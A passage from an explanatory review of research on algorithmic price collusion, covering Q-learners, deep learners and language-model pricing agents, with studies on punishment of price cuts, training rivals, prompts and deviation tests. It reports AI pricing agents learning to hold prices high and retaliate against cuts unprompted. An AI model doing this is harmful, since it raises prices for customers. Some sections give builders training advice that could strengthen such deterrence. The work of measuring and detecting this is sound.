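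These objections weaken the forced-cut test more than the experiment as a whole. For every session, Calvano and colleagues also calculated the best possible policy against the rival's final policy. In half the sessions of the main experiment, both sellers were already earning as much as they would with that best policy, and their profit measure was still 85%. Cutting the price from such a level raises profit at first, so if holding the high price is still the best a seller can do, the rival's reaction must make cutting unprofitable overall. In the other half, at least one seller could have earned more, though usually only slightly. The average loss across all sessions was 0.2%.

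A second criticism is that nobody would choose this software. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.95, less than 0.1% of the discounted total the learner is supposed to maximise comes after period 165, and that it is still pricing at random in nearly all of those first 165 periods. Random pricing earns 0.280 per period, more than the Nash profit of 0.223, but only because most of the 15 prices are above the Nash price. If the list were centred on the Nash price, random pricing would earn 0.172.

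*Artificial Collusion* also tests Q-learning against Exp3, a standard learning program that gives more weight to prices that have earned more and does not take the rival's price into account. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners each made 49% of the extra monopoly profit, counted from the first period. When one of them switched to Exp3, it made 62% and the remaining Q-learner made 26%. With a discount factor of 0.95, there was almost no difference, because neither program has time to learn anything that matters. The version published in June 2026 adds that competitors would have to use the same algorithm with the same settings and start it at the same moment, and that such synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

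Other researchers trace high prices to the way the programs learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, compare two versions of the update. An "asynchronous" learner updates only its estimate for the price it charged, as in the example above. A "synchronous" learner also works out what its other prices would have earned and updates those estimates too. When the learners gave no weight to future profits, they found that synchronous learners could reach competitive prices, while asynchronous ones could end up close to the monopoly price. A seller that ignores future profits can't be deterred by threats of retaliation, so those high prices must come from faulty learning. Their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), reports that building simple economic reasoning into the asynchronous learners also changed their prices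 significantly.

Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov use the phrase "collusion by mistake" in the title of their 2024 paper. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* says they attribute the collusion to insufficient exploration, and den Boer and colleagues say they found that more sophisticated algorithms defect to competitive prices. The 2020 results don't fit the insufficient-exploration explanation very well. Profits there tended to be highest when exploration was extensive, and sellers in those sessions were also more often playing their best available policy, although even more exploration eventually lowered profits.

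*Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) replies to Asker and colleagues and attributes their result to the way their learner explored. Asker and colleagues had started every entry in the table far too high and used no random prices. Each price the learner tries turns out worse than its entry, so the entry falls and the learner moves on to another price. The learner stops switching once the entries have fallen to realistic levels, whether or not it has found the best price.

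The 2023 paper compared random exploration with inflated starting values in the same market, where identical products cost 1 and customers would pay up to 2. Learners with no memory should end up charging just above cost. They did so with random exploration, almost always settling at about 1.07, the lowest available price above 1, but settled far higher with inflated starting values. Learners that could remember the last prices but gave almost no weight to the future also priced low with random exploration and high with inflated starting values. Random exploration led to high prices only when the learners were patient, and forced price cuts then set off punishment. The high prices that memoryless or impatient learners reached with inflated starting values involved no punishment.

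This is a good answer to Asker and colleagues, and it gives builders an easy check. If prices stay high after retraining with no memory or a discount factor of 0, the learning process is causing them. It doesn't address den Boer and colleagues' counterexample or Exp3. It also casts doubt on a 2020 robustness check in which Calvano and colleagues switched off random exploration, started the Q-table at large values, and reported that the sellers learned "to collude almost perfectly". That setup can produce high prices without any threat of punishment, so the price level in that check is poor evidence of collusion. The 2023 paper also acknowledges a puzzle raised by Epivent and Lambin, that the trained sellers punish price increases as well as cuts.

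### Neural networks in place of the table

When Q-learning uses a table, the learner can't apply its experience with a price of 1.66 to a price of 1.70. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which generalizes across similar prices and so should need less experience. Researchers disagree about whether this makes high prices more or less likely.

*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors* compares ordinary Q-learning with two deep learning methods, DQN and PPO, in markets with identical products, limited capacity or logit demand. DQN uses a network to estimate the value of each price, while PPO adjusts the policy directly in small steps. Both generally settled closer to the Nash price than Q-learning did, and both quickly outperformed Q-learners that had already been trained. Prices above the Nash level were even less likely when DQN competed with PPO, so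 a builder who trains a policy only against copies of itself may see higher prices than a mixed market would produce.

Sravon, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *How Market Volatility Shapes Algorithmic Collusion*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. They tested Q-learning, Double DQN (a DQN variant designed to avoid overestimating values), DDPG, and particle swarm optimisation, which searches for the best price against the rival's current one without learning over time. DDPG has one network that can output any price in a range and a second that judges it. With both sellers using the same program in the logit market and no demand shocks, the results were:

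| Program | Price index | Profit measure |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.56 | 46% |
| Double DQN | 0.41 | 42% |
| Q-learning | 0.36 | 36% |
| Particle swarm | 0.22 | 33% |

Much of the gap between DDPG and Q-learning may come from the length of training. Sravon and colleagues ran each simulation for 10,000 periods and scored the last 1,000. With their settings, the Q-learners were still choosing about 24% of their prices at random during the scored periods, while the deep learners' exploration would have shrunk to 1% of its starting level after about 920 steps. The Q-learners were therefore still training when they were scored, so their 36% can't be compared with the 85% that Calvano and colleagues measured after sellers had stopped experimenting.

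DDPG could also charge any price from 0 to 2, while Q-learning chose from 15 prices. DDPG's discount factor was 0.99 and Q-learning's was 0.95, so future punishment counted for more with DDPG. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors* reports on DQN and PPO, so the two studies' main results concern different algorithms. Separate evidence gives some reason to expect high prices from DDPG's family of methods, which train a policy and an estimate of its value together. The 2023 paper by Calvano and colleagues cites work by Frick in which such programs learned genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning.

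The December 2025 study measures collusion only by prices and profits, so its "most collusive" algorithm is the one with the highest prices or profits, and the ranking depends on the market. With linear demand, DDPG still had the highest profit measure, but its price index was 0.22, compared with 0.49 for Q-learning and 0.54 for Double DQN. The printed logit formula also multiplies prices by 0.25, where the standard model divides by it. That would put the Nash price at about 7.2 instead of the 1.473 that the study uses, and every price increase up to the limit of 2 would then be profitable without any collusion. This may only be a misprint, but anyone building on the result should check the code first.

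### High prices without a threat

High prices may have a third cause besides threats and a failure to optimise, the only two this dispute considers. It involves no-regret learners, which many builders would consider safe. A no-regret learner, such as Exp3, has an average regret per period that shrinks towards zero whatever its rival does.

Suppose one seller in the two-seller market uses such a learner, and the other charges 1.64 every day. The learner gradually finds its best response, about 1.55, and earns 0.295 a day, while the fixed-price seller earns 0.237. Both earn more than the 0.223 a day each would earn at the Nash price. The price index is 0.26. The fixed-price seller never changes its price, so the learner faces no threat of retaliation.

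The fixed price of 1.64 is about the best constant price a seller can choose when its rival will adapt to it. The seller could earn more for a while by dropping to 1.50, but the learner would then gradually lower its price too, simply because lower prices had become more profitable for it. The first seller's profit would end up at 0.228.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues prove that if one seller commits to any no-regret learner and the other then optimises against it, even approximately, the result can be near-monopoly prices. This holds even if the second seller must draw its prices from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the first seller does.

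A low regret score therefore doesn't guarantee competitive prices. The forced-cut test can miss this case too. A one-day cut barely changes the running scores of a learner with a long history, so its price would hardly move and the test would find no reaction. A permanent cut would bring its price down. Den Boer and colleagues recommend testing permanent price increases and decreases as well as one-period cuts, which matters a great deal when there is a no-regret learner in the market.

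## Choosing the rivals a policy is trained against

A policy learns to make money against the rivals it meets in training. If no rival undercuts it, it gets no practice at responding to price cuts. If no rival reacts to its prices, nothing discourages it from undercutting. The choice of rivals also affects which learning program looks best.

In one simulated market, a learner competes with a single rival, prices range from 1 to 50, and customers are modeled on real sales data. Each period, the learner sets a price and the rival responds halfway through. Two deep learning programs, DQN and soft actor-critic (SAC), trained in this market for 500,000 periods against each of several rivals. SAC adjusts its policy directly and receives a bonus for keeping its choices varied. When a rival follows a known rule, a computer can work out the best possible policy against it and use that to score the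 learners.

| Rival | Best way to price against it | What the programs learned |
|---|---|---|
| Always charges the same price | Undercut it slightly every time | DQN found this but kept losing it again; SAC drifted to the top of the price range |
| Undercuts by 1, however low the price | Undercut it too, but jump back up before prices fall below 24 | SAC did better; DQN tended to stick to a single price |
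| Undercuts by 1 down to 25, then jumps to 45 | Charge 25 every time, so that it keeps jumping to 45 | DQN did better |
| Charges a random price | Respond to its current price and ignore the future | Both did well, DQN sooner |

A builder who tested only the fixed-price rival would have picked DQN, and one who tested only the relentless undercutter would have picked SAC.

Another rival also charged 33, the best price for two sellers to share, if the learner did, and otherwise undercut the learner. Competing was then slightly more profitable than sharing the price of 33, and SAC did better. When the rival instead kept its price between 10 and 20 until the learner charged 33, sharing that price became the better choice. DQN did this, but SAC kept undercutting.

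The two programs also trained against each other in alternating turns of 50,000 periods, with one learning while the other's policy stayed frozen. Each quickly found a profitable reply to the frozen policy but lost its advantage when the other took its turn, and the policies never settled.

### One model, three training rivals

Tran and Yu kept the model and the market the same and changed only the training rival. Their seller was Qwen3-0.6B, an open language model with 0.6 billion parameters, in the two-seller market. Each period, the model received a prompt that gave the unit cost, mentioned one other firm with a similar product, and listed both firms' recent prices along with the model's own sales and profit, and it replied with a price. Before training, its median price was 8.60, more than four times the monopoly price, and it earned 13% of the Nash profit.

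Training used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for language models. The model played sessions in groups of eight, with 16 periods in each session. Each price was credited with the profit from its own period and later ones, using a discount factor of 0.9. Prices that received more credit than the group's average became more likely.

In self-play, prices fell to about the Nash level within 50 training rounds. The finished policy simply added 0.50 to its cost, so it charged 1.50 almost every time, which looked like ordinary competition. When Tran and Yu multiplied every amount in the market by ten, as if switching currencies, the policy still added 0.50. It charged about 10.50 when the Nash price was 14.73, and earned 11% of the Nash profit. It also ignored a rival's price cuts. It had trained against a copy of itself that never undercut systematically, so tracking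 the rival's price brought no benefit.

The next rival played tit-for-tat, charging whatever the model had charged one period earlier. A price cut against this rival wins customers for one period before the rival matches it. The model learned to stay at about the monopoly price. When Tran and Yu set the discount factor to 0, the model instead kept undercutting the rival until it reached the Nash price.

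The last rival, a cheater, normally charged the monopoly price of 1.925, but from the third period on it cut that price by 10% to 25% about half the time. The model learned to match the cuts one period late, which was profitable because the cheater had often gone back to 1.925 by then. For example, if the cheater charges 1.60 in one period and 1.925 in the next, a model that charges 1.60 in the second period earns 0.407 in that period, compared with 0.337 if it had also charged 1.925.

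Tran and Yu then paired each trained policy with a copy of itself and forced one copy to cut its price by 10% for one period. These are the results from the first training run with each rival:

| Training rival | Price against its own copy | Profit per period (Nash = 1) | Share of the cut that the other copy followed | Gain from the cut, in Nash profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0% | −0.08 |
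| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0% | +0.39 |
| The cheater | 2.00 | 1.49 | 100% | −0.18 |

The last two policies charge the same price and earn almost the same profit, so they score the same on a price index. But the policy trained against tit-for-tat never responds when another seller undercuts it. It learned to avoid price cuts that would be punished, but because tit-for-tat never cuts first, it had no experience of a cut it hadn't started and didn't learn to punish one.

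### The paired deviation test

The last two columns of the table come from Tran and Yu's test on cloned markets, the paired deviation test. In full, it works like this:

1. Let the two sellers play until the run is complete, then save everything that affects what happens next, including past prices and any notes the sellers keep.
2. Copy the market. Both versions must use the same random draws from then on, including the ones a language model uses to choose its words.
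3. In one version, replace one seller's price with a lower one for a single period. Afterwards, let both sellers set their own prices again.
4. Run both versions for several more periods. Subtract the rival's prices in one version from its prices in the other, and do the same with the discounted profits of the seller that made the cut.
5. Compare the rival's response with that of a seller that only maximises current profit.

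When both sellers charge 2.00, each sells to a third of the customers and earns 0.333 per period. In the copied market, a seller that drops to 1.80 for one period sells to 53% and earns 0.421. The extra 0.088 is about 0.39 of a period's Nash profit. If the rival ignores the cut and both sellers charge 2.00 again in the next period, the seller keeps the whole gain.

If both sellers copy each other's last price, the rival charges 1.80 in the next period while the first seller returns to 2.00. The first seller then earns 0.237, a loss of 0.43 Nash profits. The two sellers keep swapping prices every period after that. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first seller loses 0.18 Nash profits overall if this continues forever, but gains 0.20 over nine periods because it benefits in five of them and loses in four. The number of periods in the test can therefore change whether the price cut appears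 profitable.

In this example, a seller that makes its best response charges 1.69 against a price of 2.00 and 1.61 against 1.80, so it lowers its price by 37% of the cut without punishing anybody. In separate experiments with Q-learners, *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* subtracts this ordinary response from each period's price change. When the rival could see the cut, that response made up a third to a half of what would otherwise have counted as punishment.

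Tran and Yu checked the method on sellers whose behaviour they already knew. Q-learners trained in the style of Calvano and colleagues lowered their price by 1.3 times the size of the cut, and the cut lost money. A language model instructed to punish undercutting also reacted strongly. Tran and Yu also checked the pairing by running two copies without a forced cut. Models run on their own machines gave the same answer in both copies 94% to 98% of the time, but models accessed through OpenAI's online service did so only 23% to 45% of the time. This adds noise to the comparison, so such models need more repetitions.

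### How often the matching policy enforced high prices

The cheater-trained policy in the table comes from the first of nine training runs, which differed only in their random numbers. In seven runs, the policy and its copy settled at 2.00 and matched a 10% cut in full. The cut lost money in four of those seven, narrowly in two of them. In the other three of the seven, the copies passed the cut back and forth, which left the seller that started it better off.

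In one of the two remaining runs, each copy answered the other's low prices with even lower ones until both were selling below cost. In the other, one copy occasionally priced at cost for no apparent reason, the other followed, and in more than half the sessions both priced at cost for most of the second half. A builder could not have identified the two policies that failed from the training results, because the average prices of all nine policies and their responses to the cheater fell within narrow ranges.

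Even in the successful runs, only large cuts were reliably unprofitable. In the first run, with profits discounted at the training rate, cuts of 2% and 5% were profitable, a 10% cut lost slightly, and a 20% cut lost more than one period's Nash profit. The sellers were charging more than the monopoly price, so a small cut raised a seller's profit even when the other seller matched it. The results also depended on starting conditions, since a 10% cut was profitable in nearly every pair of this kind when Tran and Yu held both sellers at 2.00 for eight periods before the test.

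A market with one policy of each kind shows why testing only one seller isn't enough. The seller trained against tit-for-tat and the seller trained against a cheater both charged 2.00. When the tit-for-tat-trained seller cut its price, its rival matched the cut, and the seller lost 0.49 Nash profits. The cheater-trained seller gained 0.40 Nash profits by cutting its price, because its rival did not respond.

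The model was not told to keep prices high together with a competitor, and the matching rule was just a good way to exploit a rival that cheats. A firm could train such a policy for an innocent purpose, but it might help keep prices high if a competitor later installed the same software.

### The price war the language models missed

Starting a price war was a better response to the cheater than matching its cuts. Tran and Yu had programmed the cheater to stop cheating for ten periods if the model answered a cut with a price war, which they defined as a price at least 0.10 below both the Nash price and the cheater's own price. A price of 1.34 was low enough against any cut. Fighting a war cost 27% of a period's Nash profit, but a policy that answered every cut this way would have earned 15% more over a session than one that never responded, and 5% more than one that matched.

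None of the nine runs learned to respond to a cut with a price war, because the model almost never tried a price low enough. Each run did so between 5 and 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cut. Matching was easier to discover because the prompt included the cheater's last price but not the war price. The delayed payoff wasn't the problem, since a war early in a session would have earned about one Nash profit more than matching, and GRPO would have credited the low price with that gain.

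GRPO also learns only from differences within a group. If all eight sessions give the same answer, none earns more than the group's average, so there is no signal to change the model. Tran and Yu therefore tried PPO, which compares results with a learned estimate instead of the group's average. The model trained with PPO also learned to match and rarely tried a price war. Larger models were no more likely to try one. Four untrained models from the same family, with up to 32 billion parameters, did so twice in 31,543 responses.

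Q-learners did find the price war, because their random exploration tries every price. After three million periods, 49 of 50 used it in at least a tenth of their responses. With roughly as much experience as the language models, only one of the 50 used it at all, and in at most 6% of its responses. On the list of prices that Calvano and colleagues used, even the lowest price is too high to count as a war, so the Q-learners could only match. A builder who limits a policy to prices that seem sensible may therefore rule out its best response to a rival that keeps undercutting.

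Next, during training, Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the model's responses to a price cut with a war price, and updated the model as if it had chosen that price itself. Little changed for the first 70 to 90 rounds, but then the model began starting wars on its own. By the end of training, wars made up 30% to 58% of its own responses in four runs. In the first of these runs, the cheater cut its price 2.4 times per session instead of 6.8, and the model's profit rose from 1.30 to 1.40 times the Nash profit.

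The model went back to matching when the experimenters left the forced price wars out of the update. They also forced the same low price in periods when the rival had not cut its price, and the model learned to charge it without provocation but hardly ever in response to a cut.

In three of the four runs, the model also applied the lesson mainly in the situation where it had learned it. Two policies fought after a cut from the monopoly price, where the cheater always started, but mostly matched a cut from 2.00, the price they settled on with their own copies. Another fought in period 3 but not in period 51, apparently because the prompt shows the period number and training sessions ended after 16 periods. Only one policy fought wherever Tran and Yu tested it, and every cut against its copy lost money. In one of its 40 sessions, however, a small early difference in prices set off a war that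 ended with both copies selling at cost.

These experiments were small, with trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and runs of about 100,000 periods in a market with only two sellers. Four of the nine runs succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 14% to 79%. The cheater is an unusually rigid opponent, because a price just above the war threshold has no effect on it. A rival that cheated a little less after each low price would reward partial attempts, and a model might learn to deter it without help.

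### Models that set prices without training

Tran and Yu also tested language models that were prompted but not trained in the market. Most did not punish price cuts. With the standard prompt, six open models had average price indices from 0.26 to 2.02, but several of these indices reflected the scale of the currency more than competition. One model, Phi-4, had an index of 0.85 in the original market and −0.09 after every amount was multiplied by ten, a change that would not have affected the index of a seller that understood the market.

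GPT-5.2 was the exception. With a prompt adapted from Fish and colleagues, it fully matched a rival's 10% price cut, whereas a best response would have matched only 37% of the cut. Its prices still varied widely, and only two of eight sessions settled at high, cartel-like prices. It earned 1.14 times the Nash profit on average, but the difference could be due to chance.

One sentence in the prompt changed how the model responded to price cuts. Tran and Yu rebuilt one of the two high-priced sessions with the same history and written plans, including a rule to match lower prices, but told the model to consider only the current period. The model then lowered its price by about 40% of a rival's cut, which is roughly the best response. The models' written responses were a poor guide to their pricing. Some open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never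 retaliated.

A prompted model is a convenient simulated rival, but it needs its own deviation test, in which the builder cuts a price and observes the response. The builder can't predict from the model's name or stated plans whether it will match a price cut, and changing the objective or the currency may change its behavior.

### Mixing the training rivals

A policy trained against one partner can also become too specialised. Calvano and colleagues saw most of the extra profit disappear when they re-matched their trained Q-learners, and Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) studied why in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*. They trained pairs of Q-learners in identical markets that differed only in their random numbers. The profit measure was between 70% and 87% during training. When they froze the policies and matched sellers from different pairs, profits fell to about the Nash level.

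Two pairs could reach the same high price and still react differently to a cut. Each seller had learned a response that worked with its own partner, so when sellers from different pairs were matched, their responses moved prices away from that level. Further learning brought high profits back, but Eschenbaum and colleagues judge that it would take too long in a real market. The policies did carry over to new partners when sellers could see only their own last price, because there was less about the partner to memorise. This restriction is a serious drawback for a real shop, since a policy that can't see its rivals' prices can't respond when one of them undercuts it.

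Changing partners during training also changes the prices that sellers learn. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* reports an experiment with four sellers who competed in pairs in the two-seller market. In one version, each seller kept the same partner for all 8,000 rounds, and in the other, a random draw re-paired them after every episode of about 50 rounds. Keeping one partner raised the profit measure by 27 percentage points, averaged over training, with a 95% interval of 20 to 35. The effect was positive in all 20 comparisons.

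By the end of training, though, the difference was clear only among sellers that couldn't see each other's prices. Among those that could, it had become small enough that it might have been chance. Sellers that can't see a rival's prices can't punish a price cut, so the higher prices must have another cause. The paper suggests that two learners who always face each other tend to receive high profits at the same time, so both raise their estimates of how profitable their prices at that moment are. A builder who trains a policy against one permanent copy may mistake this effect for a profitable strategy.

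Training against more varied rivals doesn't always lead to lower prices. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each player earns more in any one round by refusing, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. The learners played half their games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random, and had to work out from play which kind of opponent they faced. They ended up cooperating, but when they trained only against another learner, or when the experimenters identified the opponent at the start, they ended up refusing.

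According to Weis and colleagues, this happens because a varied pool teaches a learner to adapt to its opponent within a game. An opponent can exploit that flexibility by rewarding concessions, and when two learners try to exploit each other this way, they push each other towards cooperation. In a pricing market, cooperation between sellers would mean high prices. The learners in this experiment could use the full history of a 100-round game, while those in the re-pairing experiment remembered only a rough version of the last prices. That may be why variety had opposite effects in the two experiments, but no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of learner in a pricing market.

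None of these studies trained a pricing policy on a broad mix of rule-based and learning rivals and then tested it on new ones. Their results still suggest what such a mix should contain:

- A rival that cuts first, by different amounts and from different starting prices. Without one, the policy may never learn to respond to a cut.
- A rival that matches or punishes cuts, so that the policy learns what undercutting can cost.
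- A rival that ignores the policy's price, and one with a floor and a ceiling that the policy can exploit. These should keep it from assuming that every seller will retaliate.
- Several learners from separate training runs, in place of one permanent copy.

The panel of opponents in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) is a useful starting point. It includes a copy of the agent, several kinds of learning program, a seller that always charges the monopoly price, and one that undercuts the agent's last price by one step. A program that follows the cheapest seller is also worth including. In a 2017 contest described in *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Competition* (2018), such a program was very hard to beat, although rankings changed substantially with the number of sellers and the type of market.

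The proportions should reflect how often the shop expects to meet each kind of competitor. Rare but costly situations can get extra training time, as the forced wars did, as long as the final score uses realistic proportions. Sessions should start at different prices and vary in length, and the policy shouldn't see a period number that has no meaning in the real market. The builder should keep a few rivals out of training, including at least one learner trained in a separate run. If a policy does well against its training rivals but badly against the held-out ones, it has probably memorised the rivals it trained against.

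## Using a language model to set prices

A general language model can set prices without any training in the market, as the prompted models that Tran and Yu tested did. Software describes the shop's situation in a prompt, the model replies in text, and the software extracts a price from the reply. Written instructions replace the reward. The model doesn't change between periods, so it can use market information from earlier periods only if the next prompt includes it.

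### From prompt to price

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, built the design that most later experiments copy, and updated their results in August 2026. In each period, their prompt contains:

- the goal, which is to maximise the user's profit in the long run
- the unit cost, and a price that no customer would exceed
- both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, with the model's own sales and profit
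- two short files, one for plans and one for insights, that the model wrote in the previous period

The model writes down its observations, replaces both files and then gives a price. The prompt doesn't include the demand formula or the fact that the rival is a program.

In one session that Fish and colleagues reproduce, the model charged 1.50 in the first period and its competitor charged 3.75. By the eighth period both charged 1.85, and in the ninth both charged 1.80. The model's notes from the ninth period include a recommendation to stay 0.25 to 0.50 below the competitor, but its price that period was only 0.05 below the competitor's previous price.

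The notes still help. With no rival in the market, GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all 12 sessions when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the software erased both files after every period. Erasing only one file made little difference. GPT-4 was also the only one of five models to pass a shorter version of this test. GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant never settled on the right price, and Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three sessions. The test is inexpensive to run, and a model that fails it is not ready to set prices against competitors.

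Language models settle on prices in far fewer periods than Q-learning does. The Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of periods or more to settle, whereas GPT-4 without a rival was pricing almost perfectly within 100. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) paired two copies of a DeepSeek model and counted them as settled once their prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods. This took 195 periods on average, or about half a year at one price a day. But each period takes longer to compute than with Q-learning. A session of 1,000 periods took two to three days, so testing such a policy thousands of times would take a lot of computing time.

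### Two prompts, two price levels

Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 sellers in the two-seller market and ran 21 sessions of 300 periods with each of two prompts. Both prompts instructed the model to pursue long-run profit and explore different strategies. One also instructed that the model "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

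With the second prompt (the sales prompt), prices over the last 50 periods averaged 1.69, a price index of 0.48. The first prompt (the profit prompt) led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. Models given either prompt said yes 20 times out of 20 when asked whether a lower price than the competitor's would usually sell more, so the difference in prices wasn't due to a difference in information.

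In sessions that paired a seller using the profit prompt with one using the sales prompt, both charged more than the Nash price, but the sales-prompt seller charged less than its rival and earned more. A builder who compared the two prompts only in self-play would choose the profit prompt, which would be a mistake if the rival used the sales prompt.

Other changes in wording had effects that were hard to predict. When the prompt added that earlier profit is better than later profit, prices stayed at 1.69 and the model's plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often, even though the addition should make a future price war matter less. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* ran two-seller simulations in English and Portuguese and found that the language influenced the outcome.

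In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. Prices averaged 1.79, a price index of 0.70, but the sellers collected only 43% of the extra monopoly profit. They would have collected about 90% if both had charged 1.79 throughout, so in some sessions they must have set unequal or badly chosen prices.

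*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* replicated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, using the same two prompts and again running 21 sessions with each. The results are stronger evidence that the prompt's wording affects prices than that language models set high prices in general. Under the profit prompt, 76% of sessions ended above the Nash price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the sales prompt, the average price was below the Nash price.

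### Do the models fear a price war?

Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in GPT-4's written plans. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war. Of those, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and 60% of the 221 came from sessions with the profit prompt.

A model's stated reasons may have nothing to do with its prices, so the researchers also tested whether changing its written notes changed its prices. They rewound each session to an early period, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights and asked it for a price again. Across 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039. Sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered prices by 0.038. Since both versions erased the insights, that step can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The notes influence the price, though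 0.039 is only about a tenth of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices.

The evidence that the models punished price cuts is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how a seller's price depended on both sellers' prices one period earlier. Under the profit prompt, a seller lowered its price by about 0.010 after its rival's fell by 0.10. Its price was slow to recover, so the total response over later periods was about 0.020. They call this consistent with rewards and punishments. But a seller that considered only today's profit would lower its price by 0.036 to 0.044 after the same cut, so these sellers followed price cuts less than ordinary competition would lead them to. This fits Tran and Yu's finding that prompted models rarely punish. A model may keep its price high because it predicts a price war that its rival would never start.

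### Sellers with different goals, data or software

Two shops are unlikely to use the same model with the same instructions and data. Keppo and colleagues began with a simple theory of why such differences should matter. The punishment in their theory is again the Nash price forever, but it follows only if the rival notices the cut. Let D be the profit from a one-period cut to the Nash price, C the profit while both sellers keep to a shared high price, N the Nash profit, and ρ the probability that the rival notices the cut. Cutting is unprofitable if the seller's discount factor is at least

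(D − C) / [D − C + ρ × (C − N)].

In the two-seller market with a shared price of 1.925, D is 0.368, C is 0.337 and N is 0.223. The threshold is 0.21 if the rival always notices a price cut and 0.73 if it notices one cut in ten. If it never notices, no amount of patience is enough.

They tested these predictions with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, in ten sessions per condition. A "patient" seller's prompt gave a discount factor of 0.95, and a "short-term" seller's gave 0. Keppo and colleagues compared every result with 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. With more sellers, the Nash price is lower and the monopoly price higher, so the table uses the correct benchmarks for each market:

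| Sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | Final price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| Two short-term | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.47 | 0.00 |
| One patient, one short-term | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.62 | 0.32 |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.58 | 0.23 |
| Two patient, one with a 14-billion-parameter model | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.78 | 0.67 |
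| One patient, one Q-learner with a frozen policy | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.51* | 0.07 |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.58* | 0.24 |
| Three patient | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Four patient | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 0.42 |
| Five patient | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51* | 0.26 |

*These sellers never settled, so the figure is the lowest seller's price in period 1,000.

Differences between sellers in patience and data lowered prices considerably, as the theory predicts. A difference in model size had little effect on the price, though prices took more than twice as long to settle. Three sellers reached exactly the monopoly price. Five sellers ended about 15% above the Nash price for five. Keppo and colleagues report 3% because they used the Nash price for two sellers as the benchmark.

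The theory may not explain the unequal-data result. In the session described in detail, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60, and the other settled at 1.55, close to its best response of 1.53. At those prices, the sellers earn about 0.248 and 0.277 respectively, both more than the Nash profit of 0.223. This resembles the earlier case of a fixed-price seller facing a no-regret learner, where prices stayed above Nash without any threat.

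The Q-learning rows are also hard to interpret. Keppo and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of software can't read each other's signals. But Eschenbaum and colleagues found that Q-learners also fail to keep prices high against Q-learners from separate training runs, so the cause may be an unfamiliar competitor rather than a different kind of software. The Q-learners may also have been poorly trained. With the stated exploration setting, each one tries only about 250 random prices during training, compared with about 250,000 in the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues.

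In a check with GPT-5-mini, with five sessions per condition, two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average. The average fell to 2.00 when one seller was short-term and to 2.09 when one couldn't see its rival's prices. Keppo and colleagues take this as confirmation that differences between sellers weaken collusion. But all three prices are above the monopoly price of 1.925, so the differences moved prices closer to it. Each seller earns 0.239 if both charge 2.31 and 0.333 if both charge 2.00, so the drop to 2.00 would have raised their profits by about 40%.

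### Four models in one market

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed models from four companies in a market with four sellers. He used each company's cheapest model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), with reasoning off or at the minimum setting. The models received a shortened profit prompt with a 20-period history. Each combination of models played 20 sessions of 200 periods, and Lee counted a session as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 periods.

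| Sellers | Average price | Price index | Profit measure | Sessions that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 1.33 | 72% | 19 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.80 | 79% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | 1.78 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 1.03 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.68 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.32 | 33% | 16 |
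| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 1.01 | 35% | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | 0.30 | −4% | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | 0.30 | −11% | 2 |
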